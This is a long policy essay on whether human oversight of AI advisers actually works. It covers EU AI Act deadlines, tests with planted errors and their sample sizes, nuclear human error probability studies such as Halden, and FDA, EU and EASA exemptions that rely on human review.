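The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and remote identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
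| AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Parliament and Council say the delay is mainly because standards, guidance and national enforcement authorities were not in place on time. The new dates don't depend on whether the standards are ready, so another postponement would need another amendment.

A provider that has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy an AI adviser in 2029 that was not designed to comply with Article 14.

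The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", one way AI in a product becomes high-risk. A system intended solely for "user assistance" doesn't count, and the provider determines the intended purpose. This could matter a great deal for AI advice, since nearly all such advice assists the user. A tool whose stated purpose is to prevent accidents still counts, but a provider that describes a similar tool as a convenience for the operator could argue that Article 14 doesn't apply.

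### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. Alternatively, an experiment could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions correctly.

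Checklists need few resources and apply to almost any system, but an organisation can tick every box even if its overseers approve everything. Experiments measure whether oversight is effective, which is what Article 14 requires, but they need people who know how to run them, and the results may not transfer from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, since a software update or a change of staff could make the old result obsolete. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result.

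That trigger seems wrong for automation bias, because a hospital can have a clear checklist, trained nurses and every button in place, and still have nurses who no longer check the outputs. A better trigger would be whether the provider's risk assessment depends on the overseer catching errors. A checklist is enough if the remaining risk is acceptable even when the overseer accepts every output. But if the risk is acceptable only because the overseer is assumed to catch, say, 95% of the errors, somebody should test whether that is true.

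Oversight also depends on conditions beyond the interface. Langer and colleagues draw on work by Sterz and others that treats oversight as depending on technical design, how people are chosen and trained, and their working conditions. A provider can vary the on-screen explanations in an experiment, but only the deployer can say what working conditions are like during an actual shift.

Some critics, such as Ben Green in his work on government algorithms, doubt that people can do what human oversight policies expect of them. The mammography experiment gives some support to that view, but the answer may differ by task. An overseer who can compare a recommended dose with a glucose reading is much more likely to catch an error than one who has to judge whether a credit score is fair. An experiment can show which tasks people can oversee. Testing is still worthwhile if the critics are right about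 a particular system, because it would show that the system's overseers fail.

Langer and colleagues warn that without a concrete standard, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, and organisations could justify theirs after the fact. Setting a threshold for human oversight in advance, as Article 9 requires for the AI, would prevent some of this.

### A test with planted errors

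A provider could test oversight by planting wrong outputs and counting how many the overseers catch in time. For the insulin software, it would first write down the pass criteria. Nurses would have to reject at least 95% of dangerous recommendations before the dose is due, and late rejections would count as misses. The criteria would also have to limit how many good recommendations nurses reject, because a nurse who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

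The planted errors should be mistakes the software has made or plausibly could make. A dose 100 times too high would test very little. Some of the errors should be omissions, such as a missing warning. As in the FDA's validation tests, the nurses should resemble real users and work in realistic conditions.

The number of planted errors depends on the miss rate the provider wants to rule out, and on how many misses it will tolerate. These are the smallest samples that support each claim with 95% confidence:

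| Claim | No misses allowed | Up to 1 miss | Up to 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers miss less than 10% | 29 | 46 | 76 |
| Overseers miss less than 5% | 59 | 93 | 153 |
| Overseers miss less than 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |

A test of the 5% claim can use as few as 59 errors, but a test that small would fail most good designs. If nurses miss 2% of dangerous doses, they have only a 30% chance of catching all 59, as they must to pass. With 153 errors and up to three misses allowed, their chance of passing rises to 63%. A provider that is confident in its design has good reason to pay for the larger test.

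One nurse can't supply all 153 results, since that would show only how careful that nurse is. If each nurse faces several planted errors, the sample has to grow by roughly this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of planted errors per nurse and ρ is the correlation between results from the same nurse. With three errors per nurse and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6, so the provider needs about 245 planted errors, which requires 82 nurses.

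Errors also have to be rare enough that nurses don't start to expect them. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, each nurse has to review 150 recommendations to see three errors, which takes five shifts at 30 recommendations a shift. This is expensive, but it costs much less than a large clinical trial, and the software company has to do it only once per design.

The provider could run the test on simulated patients. Article 9 also permits testing in real conditions, and the Omnibus extends that option to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On a real ward, the hospital would need a reliable way to intercept every planted dose before it reached a patient.

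Detecting bad oversight takes far fewer planted errors than confirming good oversight. The design fails at the fourth miss, and if nurses miss half of the dangerous doses, that comes after eight planted errors on average. A regulator that can't practically demand 245 planted errors from every provider could still ask for 20, which would expose most oversight that exists only on paper.

A pass is evidence about the errors the provider thought of planting and the nurses it recruited. It would be weak evidence that another hospital, with half the staff, would do equally well. The method also needs outputs that are known to be wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once. In hiring or lending, a tester could therefore plant a factual mistake in an applicant's record but might struggle to plant a score that everyone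 agrees is unfair.

To find out whether nurses become less careful over time, the deployer would have to keep planting errors. A hospital that planted one error a month for each of its 100 nurses would collect 1,200 results a year. If the miss rate rose from 2% in the first six months to 5% in the next six, the hospital would have about an 80% chance of detecting the change. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the AI system, but not the people who oversee it.

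## Are human error probabilities accurate enough to regulate with?

Nuclear analysts estimate most human error probabilities (HEPs) from a method, a table of base values and their own judgement, because they rarely have counts of how often people make errors. A hospital can collect such counts by planting errors and recording how often its nurses miss them. Whether the nuclear estimates are accurate enough depends on how the regulator uses them.

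Take the nuclear example in which operators are the last safeguard after a leak, and the frequency of core damage is 0.01 × 0.001 × HEP per year. Suppose a company wants to replace a display, and its analysts expect the HEP to rise from 0.01 to 0.05. The last column shows what happens if both estimates are ten times too low:

| | As estimated | If both HEPs are really ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
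| HEP with the old display | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| HEP with the new display | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| New display compared with old | 5 times worse | 5 times worse |
| Added core damage frequency | 0.4 in a million per year | 4 in a million per year |
| Under Regulatory Guide 1.174 | "Very small" | Too large to be "very small" |

The comparison between the displays is still correct because the same mistake affects both figures, but the company would wrongly conclude that the added risk is below the numerical limit. Ranking different actions by their HEPs works if the analysts are wrong by similar amounts for every action, but fails if they are far too optimistic about one and not another.

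### Kirwan's 30 analysts

In the 1990s Barry Kirwan, who later helped to develop CARA, tested three methods used in Britain for estimating human error probabilities. He asked 30 analysts, ten for each method, to estimate the error rates of 30 tasks without telling them the real rates, which he knew. About 72% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the real rate, and Kirwan concluded that the results supported the methods.

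A factor of ten is a generous target, since an estimate of 0.01 counts as a success if the real rate is anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1. If analysts' errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and are as likely to be high as low, a range around each estimate would have to extend by a factor of about 33 in both directions to contain the real rate 90% of the time. For an estimate of 0.01, the range would be 0.0003 to 0.33.

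The same assumptions show how often an analyst would put two actions in the wrong order:

| Real difference between the two HEPs | Chance of ranking them wrongly |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 36% |
| 10 times | 22% |
| 100 times | 6% |

These figures treat the two errors as independent. An analyst who is optimistic about everything would do better at ranking than the table suggests.

### Fourteen crews at Halden

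The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports a larger test, at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each handled a simulated burst steam generator tube and a simulated loss of the water supply to the steam generators, each in a standard and a complicated version. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 possible human failures. The people who assessed the predictions didn't yet know how the crews had performed, and those who analysed the crews' performance hadn't seen the predictions.

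The predictions varied widely, although every team had the same detailed description of the scenarios. In the burst tube scenarios, estimates for a single action typically differed by a factor of about 100, even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest. In the loss-of-water scenarios, estimates differed by a factor of ten or slightly more.

Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest actions, including two in which instruments had failed. In the complicated burst tube scenario, crews lost the radiation readings that normally reveal a burst, and seven of the 14 failed to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator. In the complicated loss-of-water scenario, two of the three water level readings were wrong. Seven of ten crews failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators boiled dry (simulator problems had spoiled the other four runs), and only one of the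 three successful crews had worked out that the readings were false. Every crew failed another action, for which one team had estimated a human error probability of 0.025. At that rate, the probability of two failures in a row would be 1 in 1,600.

Analysts were too pessimistic about recovery. All seven crews that missed the first deadline for emergency cooling still started it before the core would have been damaged. One team of analysts had put the chance of failing to do so at 0.31. Most teams had used the 1983 handbook's rules for dependence (how much one failure raises the chance of another). The crews had received new information as the situation developed, and the NRC concluded that analysts should pay more attention to such changes and less to whether the same people are following the same procedure.

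The study provided little information about easy actions. If all 14 crews succeed, any human error probability from 0.0001 to 0.13 is plausible by the NRC's calculation, so two analysts' estimates could differ by a factor of 100 and both be consistent with the data.

The NRC concluded that human reliability analysis (HRA) can predict how crews perform but needs important improvements. No method was consistently the most accurate, and none consistently gave cautious estimates. The second finding is a problem for regulators who accept a simple method because they assume its estimates will be too high.

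### The same method in different hands

At Halden only one method had more than one team using it, so researchers could hardly tell whether a bad prediction came from the method or the analyst. The NRC therefore organised a second study at an American plant, with nine teams and four methods. Two or three teams used each method, and this time they could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Four crews took part:

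| Action | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps and start a backup pump after cooling water is lost | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a burst tube after an earlier loss of water supply | 3 of 4 |
| Start emergency cooling after a loss of water supply | 0 of 4 |
| Isolate a burst tube, with no complications | 0 of 3 |

Three of the crews' supervisors independently ranked the actions in this order of difficulty. Most teams' estimates followed roughly the same order, though some gave the second action a higher human error probability than the first. Most methods underestimated the probability for the first action. Estimates for the same action differed by a factor of about 10 to 30, except for the easiest action, where they differed by a factor of about 1,000.

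Teams that used the same method usually produced estimates within a factor of about ten of each other, but not always for the same reasons. In some cases, one team thought the main danger was the crew misunderstanding the situation, while another thought it was the crew making a mistake in carrying out the response. A company would improve its displays if it trusted the first team but might simplify its controls if it trusted the second, so even an accurate estimate is little help to a designer if the explanation behind it is wrong.

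### Why analysts disagree

The largest differences often came from estimates of time. Two teams using a method called ASEP read the probability of a failed diagnosis off the same curve. One thought the crew had 23 minutes to diagnose the problem, which gave 0.0133. The other thought it had 36 minutes, which gave 0.0005, about 27 times lower. Their time estimates differed because they disagreed about matters such as which steps in the procedures would take up the operators' time. The second team then gave the crew credit for its training, which reduced its figure to 0.00004, more than 300 times lower than the first team's.

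Estimates also depend on how many steps an analyst divides a task into. If each step has an error probability of 0.001, a task counted as one step gets 0.001, while the same task counted as ten steps gets about 0.01. One of the ASEP teams counted more steps than the other and used different rules, and its estimates for carrying out the actions were consistently about ten times higher.

Performance shaping factors leave room for judgement too. In one scenario, earlier events had hidden the signs of the burst tube. One SPAR-H team multiplied its HEP by ten for poor ergonomics, while the other made no adjustment because the instruments were working properly. Analysts would probably disagree in the same way about AI advice, since a working screen can display a wrong diagnosis.

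Analysts seldom find out whose estimate was right, because errors are rare. If the true human error probability is 0.01, 14 crews will all succeed 87% of the time, compared with 99% if it is 0.001. An analyst can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten for an entire career without seeing evidence of it.

### What defenders can still claim

Defenders of HEPs treat a figure such as 0.01 as an estimate. Analysts are supposed to report a range around it, and a regulator can look at the upper end. This is a good answer if the range reflects the real uncertainty. Kirwan's test suggests that the range should then extend by a factor of about 33 either way, which is wider than many analysts would like to admit. A company has a good case if it meets a limit even at the upper end of such a range, but it has shown very little if only its best estimate meets the limit.

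Defenders also argue that rankings of actions are more reliable than absolute probabilities. The American study partly supports this, but at Halden many analyses ranked the actions wrongly, especially in the burst tube scenarios. The NRC points out that bad rankings can lead a plant to fix the wrong problems. Regulators can partly avoid this problem by ranking actions by their risk achievement worth, as the NRC does.

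The best defence of regulating with human error probabilities (HEPs) is that the alternatives are worse. Analysts would either leave operators out or, as in aircraft certification, assume that they will succeed. When seven out of ten Halden crews missed the deadline for emergency cooling, most analysis teams had predicted an HEP above 0.1. Many of those estimates were too low, but a designer could have seen from them that the action needed attention. The results show that highly trained crews can fail often when their instruments are misleading. They don't show how often crews fail in general, because the Halden researchers made the scenarios hard on purpose.

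Shin and Kim (2026) argue that, as automation increases, analysts should move from estimating human error probabilities to identifying unsafe control actions, which are actions or failures to act that would be dangerous in a particular situation. They point out that human reliability analysis starts from a scenario someone has already defined. An analyst who never imagines that the AI will name the wrong cooling line won't estimate how often operators believe it. But a list of unsafe actions doesn't show which ones are likely, so it is more useful to a regulator alongside a rough error probability than in place of one.

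Human error probabilities are accurate enough to show which actions deserve attention, and to compare two designs if the same team analyses both in the same way. They can show that a plant meets a numerical limit only if it does so by a very large margin.

### A new method and more data

The NRC responded to the Halden results by developing IDHEAS with the American power industry's research institute. They wanted to combine the detailed accounts some methods give of how crews might fail with the more repeatable calculations of others. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) sets out the general approach. IDHEAS-ECA, the version for assessing events at plants, followed in 2022. Both empirical studies are older than IDHEAS-ECA, so they can't show whether it makes analysts agree more. The NRC is also working on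 dependence, which the Halden study found to be a weakness of every method. The agency published a notice about its new dependence guidance in November 2025, according to *Comment on Research Information Letter Report* (Joshi, 2026).

IDHEAS uses a broader range of evidence than the 1983 handbook on which much of SPAR-H is based. The NRC drew on nuclear operations and simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. Analysts have more data as a result, but they have to assume that error rates from laboratories or other industries also apply in a control room.

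The NRC built a database called SACADA to get more data from nuclear operators. *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* describes an agreement with the company that runs the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, to fit the software into its operator training. Crews already discuss their performance with a trainer after each simulator session, and the software records the results. Plants get the software free and can choose whether to participate.

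One set of SACADA data contains 25,784 records of crew performance across 2,014 training elements, an average of about 13 records per element. Even 13 successes out of 13 are compatible with an error rate of up to 21%, so analysts have to pool similar tasks and decide which ones count as similar. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used SACADA together with HuREX, a Korean collection, to estimate human error probabilities. Such training data can replace some expert judgement, but crews in training know that a trainer is watching and that something is about to go wrong.

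### Do the old error rates apply to AI advice?

Many of the base values in use, including those from the 1983 handbook and HEART, are about 40 years old. The newest data come from digital control rooms. Korean researchers collected 165 training records from simulators of one modern reactor design between 2017 and 2019. *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes software for a method that uses such data. These control rooms have computerised procedures and advanced alarm systems, but these differ from an AI that offers a diagnosis.

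Even the move from dials to screens seems to change the error rates. The NRC asked for data from fully digital control rooms to update IDHEAS-ECA, which suggests that it didn't want to rely on older values alone. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, compared how often Korean crews corrected their errors:

| Type of error | Corrected in older control rooms | Corrected in digital control rooms |
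|---|---|---|
| Gathering or reporting information | 6 of 17 (35%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Carrying out an action | 9 of 20 (45%) | 10 of 77 (13%) |

The first difference could easily be due to chance, but the second is probably real. Park and colleagues suggest that large shared displays make information easier to find, while having to navigate through screens to reach a control gives operators more work and more chances to make errors. An analyst who applied the old correction rate to actions in a digital control room would overestimate how often crews correct their errors.

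They also examined automation, using a simplified simulator with 20 students and 20 licensed operators. Students' error rates were about four times as high on tasks with automatic control as on manual ones. Many let the automatic system raise the reactor's power and stopped watching the core temperature. For licensed operators the estimate was about 1.7 times, which was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. The automation did not give advice, so neither figure can be used as an error-rate multiplier to account for operators trusting a wrong diagnosis.

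HRA specialists writing in 2026 treat the effect of AI as an open question. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), who works at Halden and helped run the international study, asks which boundaries AI will move in nuclear operations and whether they all raise the same challenges. Shin and Kim see automation as a reason to rely less on HEPs. A company that uses an old error rate for operators with an AI adviser should therefore have to justify it with its own evidence.

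### A test that would settle it

Researchers could repeat the Halden study with an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong. Before any crew enters the simulator, several teams would use each method to predict how often crews will accept each wrong diagnosis. The crews would first get a long run of good advice. Some of the later errors should be easy to check against the plant's instruments, and others should come from a faulty sensor that also feeds the operators' displays. Other crews would face the same faults without the adviser, so that researchers could measure its effect.

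The study doesn't need a huge number of crews if the errors are hard to spot. If seven of 14 crews accept a wrong diagnosis, the true rate is probably between 23% and 77%, and an analyst who predicted 1% or 10% was clearly wrong. If none accept it, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and the test can't distinguish a good prediction from a bad one. Judging by the mammography experiment, failures may well be common enough for a study of this size.

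Regulators could reasonably use human error probabilities to compare AI advisers if most predictions were within a factor of ten and in roughly the right order. If analysts were again too optimistic about misleading information, regulators would do better to require crew tests or to assume that operators accept every wrong diagnosis.

Plants could gather evidence about crews who have used the adviser for years by including wrong diagnoses in routine training and recording the crews' responses in SACADA. If 50 crews each faced two wrong diagnoses a year and rejected them all, the data would support an error rate of no more than 3% after one year and 1% after three, provided that the crews hadn't learned to expect them.

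## When human review lightens the requirements on the AI

A nuclear company that relies on its operators in a risk assessment has to estimate, at least roughly, how often they will fail. Some AI rules give credit for human review without requiring such an estimate. The developer has to prove less about the AI, and sometimes nothing, because a person will review its output, or at least could.

A process plant can normally claim no more than a tenfold risk reduction for an operator's response to an alarm. The rules in this section set no such cap for human review. A regulator who exempts an AI because a person reviews its output may not know how often the AI is wrong or how often the reviewer misses its errors.

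### Software that a clinician can check

In 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's device requirements don't apply to this software, so its developer doesn't need clearance or a usability test. FDA explains how it interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance. The software has to meet four conditions:

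- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, a single lab result or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

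The first condition keeps AI that reads scans under regulation. The insulin software from earlier sections would probably remain regulated too, since FDA counts an insulin calculator for diabetic patients as a device, partly because the decision is time-critical.

One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Software that gives only one recommendation normally fails the third condition, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies.

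FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by telling clinicians in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it uses and how well it did in validation studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. In one example, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is still a device because clinicians can't see which variables influenced a recommendation or judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

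All of this concerns the information clinicians receive. FDA doesn't generally ask developers to show that clinicians who have the information reject bad recommendations. It says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but doesn't specify which.

FDA defines automation bias in the guidance and argues that urgency makes it worse, because people have too little time to consider other information. It therefore still regulates software for time-critical decisions, such as a tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still hasn't made clear when a decision counts as time-critical.

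### Exemptions under the AI Act

Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts some systems from the high-risk duties even though their intended use, such as hiring or deciding on welfare benefits, is on the Act's high-risk list. To be exempt, a system must meet at least one of four conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*. The examples below are from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

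| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by grade level |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work |
| It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review" | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading |
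| It performs a preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim |

The European Commission says a provider can't get the exemption "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A tool that recommends a decision on a particular case doesn't count as preparatory, and a system that profiles people never qualifies. Most AI advice for the listed uses therefore stays high-risk, and Article 6(3) relies on human checking much less than the FDA exclusion does.

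The rules still rely on human review in places. Suppose software compares officials' completed benefit decisions with past ones and flags unusual ones for a second look. The Commission says proper review should be "meaningful and comprehensive" and consider the evidence behind the original decision. But the provider doesn't have to show how often reviewers reverse a correct decision because of a flag, or overlook a wrong one that the software didn't flag.

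CV parsers, which turn job applications into structured data, can also be exempt, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). If a parser drops a qualification, a recruiter who reads only the parsed version has no reason to suspect the omission.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must document their reasons and register the system. Authorities can ask for the document, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The document must cover the system's purpose, the exemption condition it meets and the absence of profiling, but not the performance of any reviewer. The human oversight duty in Article 14 does not apply to an exempt system. A provider can therefore cite proper human review as grounds for an exemption and then have no duty under that article to design the system for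 such review.

### Tools whose output somebody verifies

In a September 2026 discussion paper, which sets no rules, EASA told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities how regulators should treat AI tools that approved organisations, such as manufacturers, use in their own work. A company qualifies a tool by showing that it is reliable enough for its job. EASA says a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If the company relies on an output in safety-related work without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

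EASA's condition is stricter than FDA's because someone has to verify the outputs, not just be able to. How much it requires depends on what "fully" and "independently" mean. Suppose a maintenance company uses AI to find cracks in photographs of engine blades. An inspector who re-examines only the blades the AI marked hasn't verified its outputs fully, since "no crack" is also an output. An inspector who looks at every blade with the AI's marks on the screen has verified the outputs fully but not independently.

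An inspector who judges every blade before seeing the AI's answer clearly meets both conditions. The tool then saves no inspection time, although it may catch cracks that the inspector missed. Companies will be tempted to use a weaker check, and EASA's paper sets no detection rate that would reveal that the check was weaker.

### The case for lighter rules

Evidence is expensive, and regulators have good reason to concentrate on the tools that could do the most harm. EASA wants the effort to match both the risk and how much people rely on the AI. A hospital shouldn't have to wait for a clinical trial before using software that looks up a guideline, and a tool that sorts school applications by grade level hardly needs the same safeguards as one that ranks applicants.

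Delay can also hurt people. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians used GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, in a chest pain scenario. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another.

FDA's latest revision was explicitly meant to speed access. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) notes that the revision lets more products reach the market without FDA review. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes FDA's commissioner as wanting to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". It also notes that FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, which it calls unusual.

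The lighter rules also keep responsibility with a person. Doctors already consult textbooks and colleagues, neither of which needs FDA clearance, and remain responsible for their decisions. Clear responsibility may also improve how well people check the AI's advice. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both commission and omission. Requiring people to comply with a procedure did not have the same effect.

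### What happens when the advice is wrong

These arguments are much stronger if the person notices most of the bad advice. Researchers can test whether people do by planting wrong advice, as in the mammography experiment. Stein reports a larger randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in which clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed hospital patients from written case descriptions. Compared with no advice, advice from an accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and advice from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

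If those effects held in practice, the AI would do more good than harm until this share of its advice was wrong:

2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 20%

With the larger benefit of 4.4 points, the figure is 28%. A tool that is wrong in 5% of cases would therefore help on average, which supports light rules for accurate tools. But under the FDA exclusion, clinicians are largely responsible for establishing that a tool is accurate, and they have to judge this from the developer's description of its own validation studies.

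Some of the clinicians also saw explanations of the AI's advice. When the advice was biased, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the improvement over biased advice without explanations was not statistically significant. This casts doubt on the assumption behind FDA's fourth condition, that clinicians can check advice once they know its basis. FDA asks for fuller information than many on-screen explanations contain, and that may work better, but developers don't normally have to show that it does.

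An editorial published with the study noted that the clinicians deferred to the AI even without the time pressure of clinical work. In the pathology experiment described earlier, time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Clinicians accept bad advice even when they have plenty of time, though FDA still has good reason to regulate AI that advises on urgent decisions.

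Older experiments point the same way. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues asked medical residents (doctors in specialist training) to interpret heart traces. The residents were right 57% of the time without help, but only 48% of the time when given computer interpretations that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

In a research programme by Mosier and colleagues, pilots said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but they did so in the simulator. A regulator therefore learns little from a questionnaire in which users promise to check the AI's output.

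Warnings don't solve the problem either. According to Stein, a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found automation bias even among users who knew the system was imperfect. Training reduces the bias more if the automation fails during the exercise than if instructors only warn that it might, but even training with failures doesn't eliminate it.

### Automation bias among safety reviewers

Regulators could make the same assumption about their own staff. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute think tank, considers what could happen when reviewers of nuclear risk assessments use AI to summarise documents, check them against requirements and flag anomalies. The paper is an argument rather than a study of reviewers, because regulators have barely begun to use such tools.

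Stein accepts that these reviewers have advantages over a pilot or a doctor. They have months to reach a decision, colleagues check their work, and they must justify their conclusions in writing. But each safeguard can weaken. Reviewers whose AI is right 95% of the time may learn that checking usually wastes effort, and they may lose the skill to do the review by hand. A written justification that copies the AI's reasoning looks like a review but adds nothing. Colleagues may not help much, since in experiments, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation failed to flag.

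Stein also gives a military example. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot missiles fired on two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, and three people died. A later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the system and training that put too little emphasis on verifying its classifications. The case shows how an organisation can reduce human oversight to a formality. But the crews had only moments to decide, so it is weak evidence about reviews that last for months.

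The argument is plausible, though nobody knows how large the effect would be. It would matter most if a company's analysts and the regulator's reviewers used similar AI, because both tools could miss the same error. The second human check would then add much less protection than it seems to.

### Do the experiments predict trained practice?

Defenders of lighter rules can object that none of these experiments reproduces ordinary work. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and a wrong decision has real consequences. Researchers plant far more wrong advice than a good tool would give. Their participants are often new to the tool, whereas regular users may learn where it fails. Experts are also less prone to automation bias than novices, though not immune to it.

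These are good reasons not to assume that a hospital would lose 11.3 percentage points of accuracy. But real users could also lose more, for instance after a year of good advice from the same tool.

Anyone who raises this objection is also rejecting an unfavourable estimate without offering a better one. A process plant company that wants credit for an operator must show that certain conditions hold. A developer whose AI gets lighter treatment because of a human reviewer is asking for much the same credit, and should have to justify it.

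### Evidence that would justify lighter rules

A regulator can start by assuming that the reviewer accepts every output. If the resulting harm would be tolerable, as it probably would be for a tool that schedules interviews, the regulator can apply lighter rules to the AI without data on the reviewer's performance. A tool that recommends antibiotics is less likely to meet this test, because the wrong drug can kill a patient.

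For tools that don't pass, the developer could run a small test with planted errors, without estimating a full human error probability. Suppose 20 doctors each see one dangerous recommendation among many good ones, and the tool passes if at least 15 of them reject it:

| Share of dangerous recommendations that doctors would reject | Chance that the tool passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 70% | 42% |
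| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% |

A pass is good evidence that doctors catch more than half of the dangerous recommendations, at least in test conditions. The regulator could then let the developer assume that human review cuts the risk by half, but not by more. If the software recommends a dangerous drug once in 200 uses, the developer would have to justify a dangerous recommendation getting past the doctor once in 400 uses. Developers who want to assume a larger reduction could run a larger test. As in the test of nurses described earlier, the pass criteria should also limit how many good recommendations doctors may reject.

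For the most important findings, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form a judgement before seeing the AI's output. This would give EASA a workable definition of "independently". If the company records the first judgement and the final one, it can also count how often reviewers abandon a correct answer because the AI disagrees.

Stein also wants organisations to track how often reviewers accept the AI's recommendations and how many secretly inserted errors they detect. A rise in the acceptance rate from 90% to 97% could mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking, and the number of inserted errors they detect would help to show which.

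FDA could ask for such evidence by specifying when developers need usability testing. It could call for testing of any software whose wrong recommendations might cause serious harm, and ask that the test include some wrong recommendations. Developers of excluded software don't apply to FDA, so they would keep the results and produce them if FDA questioned the exclusion. The law also allows the government to bring software back under regulation, after notice and public comment, if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Poor test results could support such a decision.

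When it finalises its guidelines, the European Commission could ask providers whose exemption depends on proper human review to explain in their self-assessment how they know the review works. Authorities can already request the self-assessment, so this would need no new procedure. EASA could require companies that rely on human verification instead of qualification to plant errors regularly and record how many their inspectors find.
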